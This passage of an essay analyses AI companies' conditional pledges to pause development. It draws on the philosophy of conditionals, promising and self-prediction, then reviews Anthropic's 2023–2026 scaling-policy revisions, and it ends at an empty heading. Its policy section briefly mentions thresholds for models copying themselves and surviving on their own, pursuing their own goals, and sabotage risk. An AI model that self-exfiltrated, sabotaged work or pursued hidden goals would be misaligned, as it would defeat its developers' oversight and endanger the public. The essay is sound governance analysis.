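| Outcome | Probability | "No trigger or a halt" | The promise to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, and the company halts | 0.02 | True | Kept |
| Trigger, and the company carries on | 0.08 | False | Broken |
| No trigger | 0.90 | True | Neither kept nor broken |

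The material conditional has a probability of 0.92, which is the 0.90 probability that the trigger does not occur plus the 0.02 probability that it occurs and the company halts. Yet the company would probably not halt if the trigger occurred. If the probability of the trigger fell to 0.01, the conditional's probability would rise to 0.992, even though the probability of halting given the trigger would still be 0.2. The 0.92 is therefore a poor measure of the company's reliability, because it is high mainly due to the trigger being unlikely.

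It is similarly hard to say what counts as carrying out the pledge. In an example that Edgington and Ferrero discuss, a nurse has to change a patient's dressing if the patient is still alive in the morning. On the material reading, the nurse could comply by killing the patient. Ferrero doesn't think the example is decisive, because the nurse's other duties already explain why the killing is wrong.

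Ferrero's stronger argument is that preventing the condition is a different achievement from acting on it. In the opera, Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, but would much rather the attempt never happened. If Masetto prevents the attempt, he hasn't carried out his plan to beat Don Giovanni. The plan has become moot, meaning that nothing would now count as carrying it out. An AI company whose safeguards keep the trigger from ever occurring has likewise done something better than halting, but its success is not evidence that it would have halted if the trigger had occurred.

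Some philosophers still defend the material reading, including Silva (2023) in *Making Conditional Speech Acts in the Material Way*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers one reply they could give, that people tacitly rule out perverse ways of complying with an order. That might deal with the nurse example. But the reply is about what counts as obedience, so it does not help with the 0.92, which is about how confident a reader should be in the company.

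### Adams's thesis and Lewis's proof

A better method comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1929 that people judge an "if" sentence by supposing the first part and then asking how likely the second part is. Ernest Adams developed the idea in the 1960s. According to Adams's thesis, the assertability of "If A, then B" (roughly, how appropriate it is to say) is given by the conditional probability of B given A. For example, most people say the probability that a die shows six if it lands on an even number is one third. The material conditional gives two thirds, because it is also true whenever the die lands on an odd number.

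By Adams's thesis, a company with a resolve of 0.2 should not say "If the trigger occurs, we will halt" as a forecast. The probability that it would halt given the trigger is only 0.2, however unlikely the trigger is.

It is tempting to suppose that 0.2 is therefore the probability that some statement about the company is true. David Lewis proved in 1976 that this cannot be so in general. Let T be the trigger and H a halt, and suppose there were a statement S whose probability always equalled P(H | T), the probability of a halt given the trigger, whatever the believer had learned. The proof then takes four steps:

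1. By the law of total probability, P(S) = P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H).
2. If the believer learns that the company halts, the chance of a halt given the trigger becomes 1. S has to match it, so P(S | H) = 1.
3. If the believer learns that the company does not halt, that chance becomes 0, so P(S | not H) = 0.
4. Substituting these values gives P(S) = P(H). But P(S) was supposed to equal P(H | T), so P(H | T) = P(H).

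Such a statement could exist only if the trigger made no difference to the chance of a halt. For the company in the table, P(H | T) is 0.2 and P(H) is 0.02, so no such statement exists. Philosophers call this a triviality result because the equation can hold throughout only for beliefs so simple that they give positive probability to at most two incompatible possibilities, fewer than the three in the table.

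The proof assumes that S keeps the same meaning as beliefs change, and that people learn by becoming certain of something and adjusting their other beliefs to fit. Some critics objected that "the company does not halt" might be too unspecific to be all that anyone learns. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, answered with one version of the proof that uses only a finite set of detailed pieces of evidence, and another in which evidence raises a probability without taking it to 1. Lewis accepted Adams's thesis, which he called "well established", but argued against the neatest explanation of it, that "if" sentences have truth conditions whose probability always matches the conditional probability.

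Philosophers still disagree about how widely the result applies. Fitelson (2019) argues in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals* that arguments like Lewis's assume too much about what rationality requires. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an unpublished proposal Lewis made in 1969 avoids the problem. Other theories let the meaning of the "if" sentence vary with the speaker's evidence, or treat the sentence as more complicated than an ordinary statement.

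This affects how to treat a conditional forecast when the trigger never comes, but not how to calculate a company's resolve. In 1936 Bruno de Finetti suggested treating the "if" sentence as true if both parts come true, false if only the first does, and undefined if the first does not. The relevant probability is then the chance that the sentence is true given that it is either true or false. For the company in the table, this is 0.02 / 0.10, again 0.2.

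Bets make the difference easier to see. For this company, a ticket that pays $100 if it halts is worth $2, while one that pays $100 unless the trigger occurs and the company carries on is worth $92. To measure the company's resolve, a ticket would have to pay $100 if the company halts after the trigger, pay nothing if it carries on, and be fully refunded if the trigger never occurs. That ticket is worth $20, but nine times out of ten there is no trigger, so the buyer gets the $20 back and the price is never tested.

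### When a company has broken its promise

A company breaks a conditional promise if the trigger occurs and the company does not halt. If the trigger never occurs, it has neither kept the promise nor broken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who promises to go to the doctor if the pain gets worse. If the pain gets better and the person stays at home, they have not broken the promise, even if they would have stayed at home had it got worse. Likewise, a company that would have ignored its trigger breaks no promise if the trigger happens never to occur. Outsiders may still complain that the company promised insincerely, but that is a separate complaint and needs different evidence.

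The case is less clear when the company avoids finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold, for example by stopping the tests that could show it. If the pledge is about what its models can actually do, the company breaks it by continuing development after a model has crossed the threshold without adequate safeguards, even if the company doesn't know. Its ignorance is a poor excuse if it chose not to test, though it would be a decent one if it had tested carefully and got an ambiguous result.

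If the pledge applies only when the company itself declares that a threshold has been crossed, the company can comply with the wording by not testing. Edgington describes a head of department who agrees, at Fred's request, to have him give the Kant lectures if his appointment is extended, and who then does everything possible to stop the extension. Hardly anyone would accept that this was doing what Fred asked. A company that stops testing acts similarly, although outsiders often do want the trigger to be prevented. Improving safeguards prevents it by removing the danger, whereas stopping tests only keeps the company from knowing about the danger. Since a company can't respond to a crossing it doesn't know about, one that seriously intended to halt would keep testing.

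A company that has promised to pause may not be free to redefine the trigger later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises explains that people are free not to make promises but must keep the ones they make, and that they owe this to the particular people they promised. Suppose a company pledges to halt development if AI research doubles in speed without adequate safeguards, and later changes "doubles" to "triples". If research then reaches two and a half times its old speed, still without adequate safeguards, and the company carries on, it has complied with the new wording but broken the original promise.

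Revising a pledge does not always break it. If the new wording still requires a halt in every situation where the old wording did, the company has only clarified its promise or made it stricter. A revision also breaks nothing if the company reserved the right to amend its pledge from the beginning. But in that case the company only ever promised to halt if it crossed whatever threshold it recognized at the time, which is a much weaker promise.

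The hardest case is a company that announces it is withdrawing its pledge before the conditions for a pause are met. If the pledge was only an intention, the company may drop it when its reasons change. If it was a forecast, the company should revise it when the evidence changes. But if it was a promise, other people are entitled to have the company keep it, and announcing the withdrawal does not cancel that entitlement. A friend who was promised help with a move can release the person who promised it, but it's hard to say who could release a company from a promise to the public.

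Advance notice of withdrawal still matters. A legislature that put off writing a law because of the pledge could use two years' warning, but a week's warning would be nearly useless. If the pledge allowed withdrawal after a stated period, a company that waits out that period has not broken the pledge. Otherwise withdrawal is a breach, though a less serious one than silently continuing development after the condition for pausing is met.

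The company's reason for withdrawing matters too. Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that to promise something is to express that one has resolved to do it, and that a resolution commits a person to act, all else being equal. According to a review of Richard Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton defines a resolution as an intention designed to stand firm against contrary inclinations the person expects to feel. For an AI company, the most predictable such inclination is the wish to keep up with its rivals. A company that withdraws because its rivals are pulling ahead is therefore giving in to the pressure its pledge was supposed to withstand, whereas one that discovers its threshold measures the wrong thing has a reason to withdraw that it could not have foreseen.

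### Pledging to halt at 60%

Suppose a company's directors privately put its resolve at 60%. Can they sincerely pledge to halt?

The directors seem to face a dilemma that *Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić 2013) describes for promises in general. If they believe the company will halt, they do so despite evidence of a 40% chance that it won't, which seems irrational. If they don't believe it, the promise seems insincere. Promises to stay faithful or to quit smoking raise the same problem, since the people who make them usually know how often others have failed.

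Marušić answers that such promises can be both sincere and rational. When it is up to us whether we do something, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether we can rationally believe we will. A smoker who has excellent reasons to quit, and decides to, need not judge their chances by the failure rate among smokers alone. In the 3:AM Magazine interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić gives resisting temptation as the standard case. By this argument, directors who have strong reasons to halt and the power to do it could rationally believe that they will.

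Evidentialists, who think that people should believe only what their evidence supports, instead recommend promising to try. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) argue in *Promising to Try* that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise to try rather than to act. In their example, someone is considering whether to promise to wait for a partner deployed to war, knowing that people tend to break such promises. Promising to try to wait might be more responsible.

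Marušić objects that it isn't clear what a promise to try commits anyone to. He adds in *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017) that promising only to try is always wrong when the action is entirely up to the promisor, because it disguises a possible choice as a matter of circumstances. This objection seems right for a company that controls its own training runs. If the company announced that it would "try to halt", readers could reasonably ask what might prevent it from halting. "Try" would be more natural in a promise to get competitors to halt as well.

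*The Promising Puzzle* takes a third position. It accepts the evidentialists' rule, arguing that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but holds that a person's evidence often supports the belief that they will succeed where they or others have failed. A company might know that its board has delegated the decision to someone who would certainly stop the run, which would justify more confidence than the industry's record does. But if the directors have taken all this into account and still put their chance of pausing at 60%, they should not make the promise.

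In Holton's view, intending to do something requires at most a partial belief that one will succeed. If a sincere promise needs only a real intention to keep it, the directors can sincerely pledge to halt while putting the probability that they will at 60%.

However, Holton also thinks that intentions themselves can be partial. Someone with overdue library books may pack the books to return them and a laptop to renew them online, without yet being committed to either plan. A board could be in the same state if it had prepared both to halt and to argue for carrying on. An ordinary conditional intention would describe some of these boards just as well, such as one that has decided to halt unless a final review clears the safeguards. But if a board says "We will halt" when it hasn't chosen between its plans, it is claiming a decision it hasn't made.

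So whether the pledge is honest depends largely on where the other 40% comes from. Directors who have decided to halt, but worry that they will weaken under pressure, can make the pledge sincerely, though they would be more honest still if they published the 60% beside it. Directors who intend to halt only if competitors do, and don't say so, are misleading people. *A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass, 2009) examines a comparable problem in contract law. Under the doctrine of promissory fraud, someone who makes a contractual promise implicitly represents that they intend to perform it. Nobody intends to perform in every circumstance, so the law cannot treat every unstated condition as fraud, but Klass thinks some clearly should lead to liability. If the principle applied to public pledges, an unstated condition about competitors would be a strong candidate, because competitors are very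 likely to carry on.

Even if Marušić is right, the argument gives outsiders no reason to be more than 60% confident of a halt, since the decision isn't up to them. It may not give the directors much reason either, because the company may have a different board by the time a trigger occurs, whereas a person who promises to quit smoking will make the later decision to refuse a cigarette.

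## Whether an organization can forecast its own decision

A board that puts its chance of halting at 60% is forecasting its own choice, and some philosophers think nobody should do that while still choosing. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a person deciding between options should not assign probabilities to them. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends much the same thesis. On this view, other people may assign probabilities to the decision at any time, and the decider may do so when not deliberating.

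A familiar idea is that someone who is certain of what they will do has nothing left to decide. The thesis goes further by ruling out every other probability too, such as 30% or 60%.

### The betting argument

Spohn's argument concerns what happens when the person buying a ticket on a pause also decides whether to pause. It has four steps:

1. A person's probability for an event is the rate at which they would consider a bet on it fair, meaning the price of the ticket divided by the prize.
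2. Someone who bets on their own choice can make sure of winning. They should therefore take the bet whenever the profit exceeds what they give up by choosing that option.
3. The profit is the prize minus the price, and it can change while the rate stays the same. So no rate separates the bets they should take from those they should refuse.
4. They therefore have no betting rate for the option and, by the first step, no probability for it.

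In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz shows that whether to accept a bet on your own decision can depend on the bet's size as well as its rate. His figures fit a company well. Suppose a board thinks that carrying on is worth $4 million more than halting. If a ticket costs $10 million and pays $15 million if the company halts, the board should buy it and halt, because the $5 million profit exceeds the $4 million lost by halting. A ticket that costs $4 million and pays $6 million has the same rate, two thirds, but the board should refuse it because the profit is only $2 million.

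Levi's version treats the bet and the choice as one decision. A board that prefers halting can buy a ticket that pays out if it halts, and then halt, so it should pay any price up to the full prize, which makes its betting rate 100%. If that rate is its probability of halting, the board is certain it will halt and can no longer seriously consider carrying on. But principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out some of a person's options, and here no options would be left to rule out. Levi concludes that the board should not assign a probability to its own decision. He allows that someone could hold such probabilities without contradiction, but thinks they would be useless, because people choose the act they like best however likely they are to choose it.

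### Three replies

Rabinowicz objects that a board can bet on halting without having decided to halt. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but would not accelerate unless sure of swerving. Levi answers that the board controls both parts of its decision, so it cannot be unsure of either. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rate for its options, since the offer of a bet can change what the agent is likely to do. He concludes that the first step is wrong, and that probabilities are not always betting rates.

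Hájek writes in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that he is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight, but that if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it, so the bet would interfere with what it is meant to measure. He also thinks that people making a decision have plenty of evidence about themselves, including their past choices and present leanings. If someone is weighing two job offers and one university adds $10,000 to the salary, they will naturally think they have become more likely to accept that offer, even though they are still deciding.

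The decision theorist James Joyce goes further and argues that beliefs about one's own coming decision are essential to human agency. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains how this works. As an option comes to look better, the person grows more confident of choosing it, and that confidence helps bring the choice about, so the belief supplies its own evidence. But Joyce agrees with Levi's side that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and he holds that people who are deliberating are entitled to ignore evidence about what they will probably do. Liu and Price conclude that the dispute is largely about words, because others would call Joyce's partial beliefs half-formed intentions.

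The replies seem to defeat the betting argument, since a probability can exist even if betting fails to measure it. But outsiders should still be cautious about a board's stated probability for its own decision. If the number rises and falls with the board's leaning, it mostly reflects how close the board is to deciding, and the board can change it without learning anything new.

### Two years before the decision, and on the day

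Levi accepts that people can predict their own future choices the same way they predict other people's. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, likewise argues that the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts is best understood as covering acts a person can perform now. Spohn once seemed willing to extend the ban to future acts but, as Rabinowicz notes, later changed his mind.

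A ban on predicting one's own future choices would make planning very difficult. In a game that Rabinowicz describes, the first player can stop at once and receive 9, or continue and receive 10 if the other player cooperates and the first player then makes the right final move. If either condition fails, the first player gets nothing. Even if the other player is certain to cooperate, continuing is worthwhile only if the first player is more than 90% sure of making the right final move.

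A board asked in 2026 about a halt in 2028 usually isn't yet deciding whether to halt, and some of the people who will decide may not have joined the company. The forecast also depends on whether the trigger occurs, which depends largely on models and safeguards. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that people can treat their own future action as an intellectual problem only by "dissociating" their future self. A company can do this quite easily if its board will have changed by the time of the decision.

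The objection returns if the board is now making some other choice that affects the later one. Suppose it is deciding whether to build up a cash reserve that would see it through a long pause. With the reserve the chance of a halt is 50%, and without it 10%. If the board announces an overall chance of 30%, anyone who knows the other two figures can work out how likely it thinks it is to build the reserve:

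> (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.50

That is a probability for the choice it is making now. The board can avoid the problem by publishing the 50% and the 10%, because the thesis permits probabilities conditional on an option. It can add an overall figure once it has decided about the reserve.

A 30% forecast has a different effect on the day of the decision. Suppose the trigger has occurred and, while the directors are meeting, the chair tells reporters that there is a 30% chance of a halt. That figure may already be out of date, because the directors may be revising it. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) gives a similar example. Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler is guilty, learns something new over lunch, and walks around the garden thinking about it. A policeman who then reported that she "is 75% confident" would mislead his superior, because she is revising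 that figure.

Liu and Price also discuss the electronic system that settles disputed line calls in tennis. A spectator may predict the system's ruling, but the system can't make a ruling by predicting what it will rule. Similarly, reporters who ask the board whether it will halt AI development want its decision. "We haven't decided" would be a fair answer, but "30%" makes the outcome sound like something that will happen to the directors rather than something they will decide. An employee could give the same figure without evading the question, as could a director who expected to lose the vote.

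### Whose 30% it is

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organization can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and aims that may differ from those of its members. Hájek points out that people already attribute beliefs, and even degrees of belief, to groups, and he finds the ban on self-forecasts especially implausible for groups. But someone still has to produce the group's forecast, and its members may disagree about how the group decides.

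Suppose a company has pledged to halt if a model has crossed the threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. Its three directors vote as follows:

| | Has the model crossed? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the company halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

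Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a halt while a majority also rejects the halt. The company will halt if the board votes on the two conditions separately, and carry on if it votes only on whether to halt.

The procedure therefore affects the forecast too. If each director independently has a 60% chance of answering yes to each of the first two questions, each has a 36% chance of favoring a halt. If the board votes directly on halting, the chance of a majority in favor is then about 30%. If it votes on the two questions separately, the chance that both get a majority of yes votes is about 42%. Two people who knew the directors equally well could give different forecasts because they expected different procedures.

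People within the company will also have different information, so even careful estimates may differ. The chief executive might say 10%, the typical director 30% and the safety staff 50%. Averaging these figures wouldn't necessarily give the company's own view, because the chief executive may be able to stop a training run on their own, while the safety staff may have no say.

A director who forecasts the board's decision is partly forecasting their own vote. On a board of three, if the other two directors are each equally likely to vote either way, a director's yes vote gives a 75% chance of a halt and a no vote gives 25%. A director in this position who puts the chance of a halt at 60% therefore implies a 70% chance that they will vote yes. Staff who have no vote don't have this problem, although they know less about how the directors are leaning. An announcement of "30%" would be much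 easier to interpret if the company said who made the estimate and whether they would take part in the decision.

### When the reason to halt has weakened

The forecaster has to consider whether the board can really intend to halt. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, they will receive the money in the morning and will then be free not to drink.

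By the afternoon, the person will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will only make them ill. They can foresee this at midnight, so they can't sincerely intend to drink, even though they have excellent reasons to have that intention. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like, because reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs.

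An AI company can similarly get many of the benefits of a pledge early, such as safety-minded recruits and perhaps lighter regulation, while the cost of halting comes later. Unlike the person with the toxin, the company would normally have a good reason to follow through, because continuing would be dangerous. But that reason may look weak when the time comes to halt. Suppose halting costs the company $2 billion. If the company is well ahead of its rivals, halting prevents harm that the board values at $5 billion. If several rivals have equally dangerous models, halting prevents only $0.5 billion of harm. A board that expects its rivals to have caught up by then will find it hard to intend to halt, even if it wants to have that intention. Anthropic's executives gave a similar reason for dropping the company's original promise in February 2026.

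Kavka's contract forbids the person from hiring a hitman to kill them if they don't drink the toxin, or from promising someone who would never release them that they will drink it. A company is free to make that second kind of commitment, and a public pledge is one example. If breaking the pledge would cost the company $2 billion in lost staff and contracts, halting becomes the better choice even when its rivals have caught up. A pledge can therefore help a company form the intention to halt, but only if the company would lose enough by breaking it, or if its directors care about keeping their word for its own sake.

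The company also faces no brain scanner, so it can collect much of the benefit without forming the intention at all.

### Pledging when failure seems likely

If a board expects to continue developing AI after a trigger, should it still pledge to halt? Philosophers have discussed this kind of question using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith devised in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the case.

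A student asks a professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and gives comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, someone else will give mediocre comments, and the student will get a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but never reads the paper, the student will get no job. The professor could do the work but, after agreeing, would put it off.

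Possibilists say the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course he could take, while actualists say he should decline, because agreeing would actually lead to the worst result. For an AI company, the best outcome might come from pledging to pause and then pausing. If the company made no pledge, the legislature might pass a reasonably good law. The worst outcome would come if the legislature relied on the pledge and the company kept developing AI. A possibilist would tell the company to pledge and keep its word, while an actualist would tell it not to pledge if it was going to break its word.

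Jackson and Pargetter (1986) defend the actualist answer in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. According to a passage that the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, the professor ought to say no, but also ought to say yes and then write the comments. Nobody can do both, but the professor ought to say no only because the comments would never get written after a yes. If the professor did say yes and write them, the obligation to say no would no longer hold.

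Timmerman and Cohen raise the objection that actualism lets agents avoid moral obligations. A company could escape any duty to pledge by being unreliable. But a company that followed the possibilist's advice and pledged to pause, then kept developing AI, would leave the public worse off than if it had never pledged.

Unlike the professor, who is certain to fail, a company may have some chance of success. Suppose that, after a trigger, having kept a pledge is worth 10, having declined to pledge is worth 5, having broken a pledge is worth 0, and nothing else is at stake. A company with a 60% chance of keeping its pledge should then make one, because the pledge is worth 6 on average. At 30% the pledge is worth only 3, so the company should decline and leave the matter to the legislature. The break-even point is 50%, but it would be lower if the law were likely to be bad.

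The answer also depends on who will make the later decision. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman call a set of acts "securable" if the agent can now form an intention that would lead to the whole set. If a future board would continue development no matter what the present directors intended, the present directors can't secure a halt. A possibilist might still say that the company ought to pledge and then halt, since the same company will exist at both times. But its present directors are more like someone promising that a colleague will do the work. If they know the future board won't halt, the actualist answer seems clearly better.

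### Forecasts that change the decision

A published forecast can change the chance it describes. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of halting if it says nothing, and it announces that figure. Its staff had assumed a halt was much more likely, so they are alarmed and press the board to take the danger more seriously. A higher figure would have worried them less. Suppose also that, after any announcement, the true chance is 60% minus half the announced figure.

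| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 30% | 45% |
| 45% | 37.5% |
| 37.5% | 41.25% |
| 40% | 40% |

The company's 30% forecast was accurate until the company published it and people reacted. Publishing 45% would be wrong in the other direction, but 40% would be correct. Here 40% is a fixed point, a value that the reaction leaves unchanged. Central banks that publish their own expected interest rates have a similar problem.

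Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that social scientists can in principle make correct public predictions even though people react to them. The proof is short for a single probability. If a company announces a 0% chance of pausing, the true chance can't be lower, and if it announces 100%, the true chance can't be higher. So as the announced figure rises from 0% to 100%, the true chance minus the announced one starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If the true chance never jumps along the way, the difference must be zero for at least one announced figure, which is then an accurate forecast. To find that figure, the company still has to know how people will react.

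The proof fails if reactions jump. Suppose regulators prepare to intervene whenever the announced chance is below 50%, which raises the true chance to 80%. At 50% or above they do nothing, and the true chance is 20%. No announcement can then be correct. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where predictions tend to defeat themselves.

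A more recent paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect events. This is compatible with the example if "accurate" means right on average. If a company tossed a coin to decide between announcing 49% and 51%, its average forecast and the average true chance would both be 50%, but each announcement would be badly wrong and of little use to someone who needs to know about one particular halt.

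A forecast can also have more than one fixed point, meaning a value that would be accurate once announced. If a company announces a high chance of halting, its customers may arrange other suppliers and its staff may prepare, which would make a halt less disruptive. Suppose the true chance is 80% after any announcement of 50% or more, and 10% after any lower one. The company could then truthfully publish either 10% or 80%. The board can't determine from evidence about the company which figure to publish, so it has to choose, and its choice greatly affects the chance of a halt.

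## What AI developers pledged and what they did

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

That commitment implied a duty to pause whenever a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, whatever other companies were doing.

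The promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic seems never to have announced a pause under it. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections when it released a new model, Claude Opus 4, so it had no need to stop. Eight days earlier it had revised its security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had also changed one of its original thresholds in October 2024, so that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards.

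A critic could say that Anthropic lowered its standards as its models approached them. Anthropic said it made the 2024 change because the ability, at the level it first considered, didn't call for the stricter safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because a company also learns the most about a threshold when its models are close to it.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. Anthropic had not yet made any pledges at the time, and the delay was longer than any pause it announced in 2026.

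### The rewrite of February 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds in early 2026 was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own, but would not by itself have required a pause.

On 10 February Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and so did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

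Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later, on 24 February. The note is unlikely to have prompted the change, because a full rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks. But Anthropic withdrew its promise just as it was finding it harder to say that a threshold was still some way off.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone gets a worse result than all could get by acting together. The argument runs as follows:

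1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do.
2. The old policy committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe, even if other companies did not do the same.
3. If Anthropic paused and the others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace.
4. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research and to "advance the public benefit".
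5. A pause by one careful company could therefore leave the world less safe.

The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, full logging of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. The company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced."

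### The commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay are in Appendix A of the policy. They concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
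| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

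The table does not cover the case in which several companies are closely matched and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, which is the one it describes in its collective-action argument and perhaps the most likely.

Suppose that in February 2026 an outsider saw a 60% chance that Anthropic would build a highly capable model within two years without adequate safeguards. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to pause in every such case. Under Appendix A, its promise applies only if it also has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safety measures. If there is a 25% chance of that when Anthropic has such a model, the chance that the promise applies is 15%. Even if Anthropic were certain to keep its word, there would be a 45% chance that it had such a model and no promise applied.

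The need for evidence lowers the figure further. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it often won't know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment. It might have a lead but be unable to show it, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

A pause under the first commitment would probably also be short. It would end when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Amodei has written that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

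### The dispute over the change

Some people supported the rewrite because they saw it as more honest. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, concluded that it is better to be open about constraints than to keep commitments "that won't be followed in practice." They also valued the new risk reports and safety roadmap, but noted that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

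Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must both approve the report.

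Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post about a later delay, RogerDearnaley defended the reasoning itself, supposing that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if a competitor does. Under that assumption, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

Those figures assume that the other companies continue development. Suppose instead that everyone slowed down, and that this gave a 90% chance of a good result. Stopping would then be the better choice if it had more than a two-thirds chance of getting the others to slow down too. That would be a lot of influence for one company to have, but a public promise made years in advance, with competitors and governments watching, might have more influence than a sudden stop.

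Critics can also object that every company could use Anthropic's argument. If each developer waits for the others to become safe, none has to stop, even if all would prefer a general halt. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable safeguards.

Anthropic acted before the problem had arisen, which supports both sides. It gave the public some warning, which is better than announcing during a crisis that the promise no longer applied. But it also gave up a definite promise because of a situation that might never have arisen.

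How much protection outsiders lost in February depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise under pressure. If the chance was only 20%, they lost little and gained a more accurate picture of what Anthropic would do, but if it was 90%, they lost a great deal. Outsiders couldn't tell from the policy how likely Anthropic was to keep the promise. A published estimate, made in 2025 and updated as competitors caught up, would have helped settle the argument.

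### Freedom to pause and the call for a joint halt

Some readers of the new policy wondered whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy didn't require it to. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it would "remain free" to pause development in any circumstances it thought appropriate. Anthropic said this had already been true under version 3.0.

This permits Anthropic to pause but doesn't require it to, so continuing development wouldn't break it. It doesn't make the company any more or less willing to pause, but it is a reminder that a pause can happen without a trigger. Readers would have needed a numerical estimate to know how often to expect that.

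Anthropic then issued three more versions of the policy. On 29 April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. On 26 May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, redefined the threshold for automated research but kept the collective-action argument almost word for word.

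In June Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated pause. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown, and that both released flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight.

A developer that offers to pause if others do doesn't break that offer by releasing a model, because the condition hasn't been met. But the condition is hard to meet. If a joint pause needed four other developers to agree, and each had an independent 60% chance of agreeing, there would be only a 13% chance that all four would. The true figure might be higher, since each agreement makes the next more likely. A developer can still make this offer while being very unlikely to pause, and a reader who heard only "Anthropic supports a pause" could easily have thought a pause was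 more likely.

### The pauses of summer 2026

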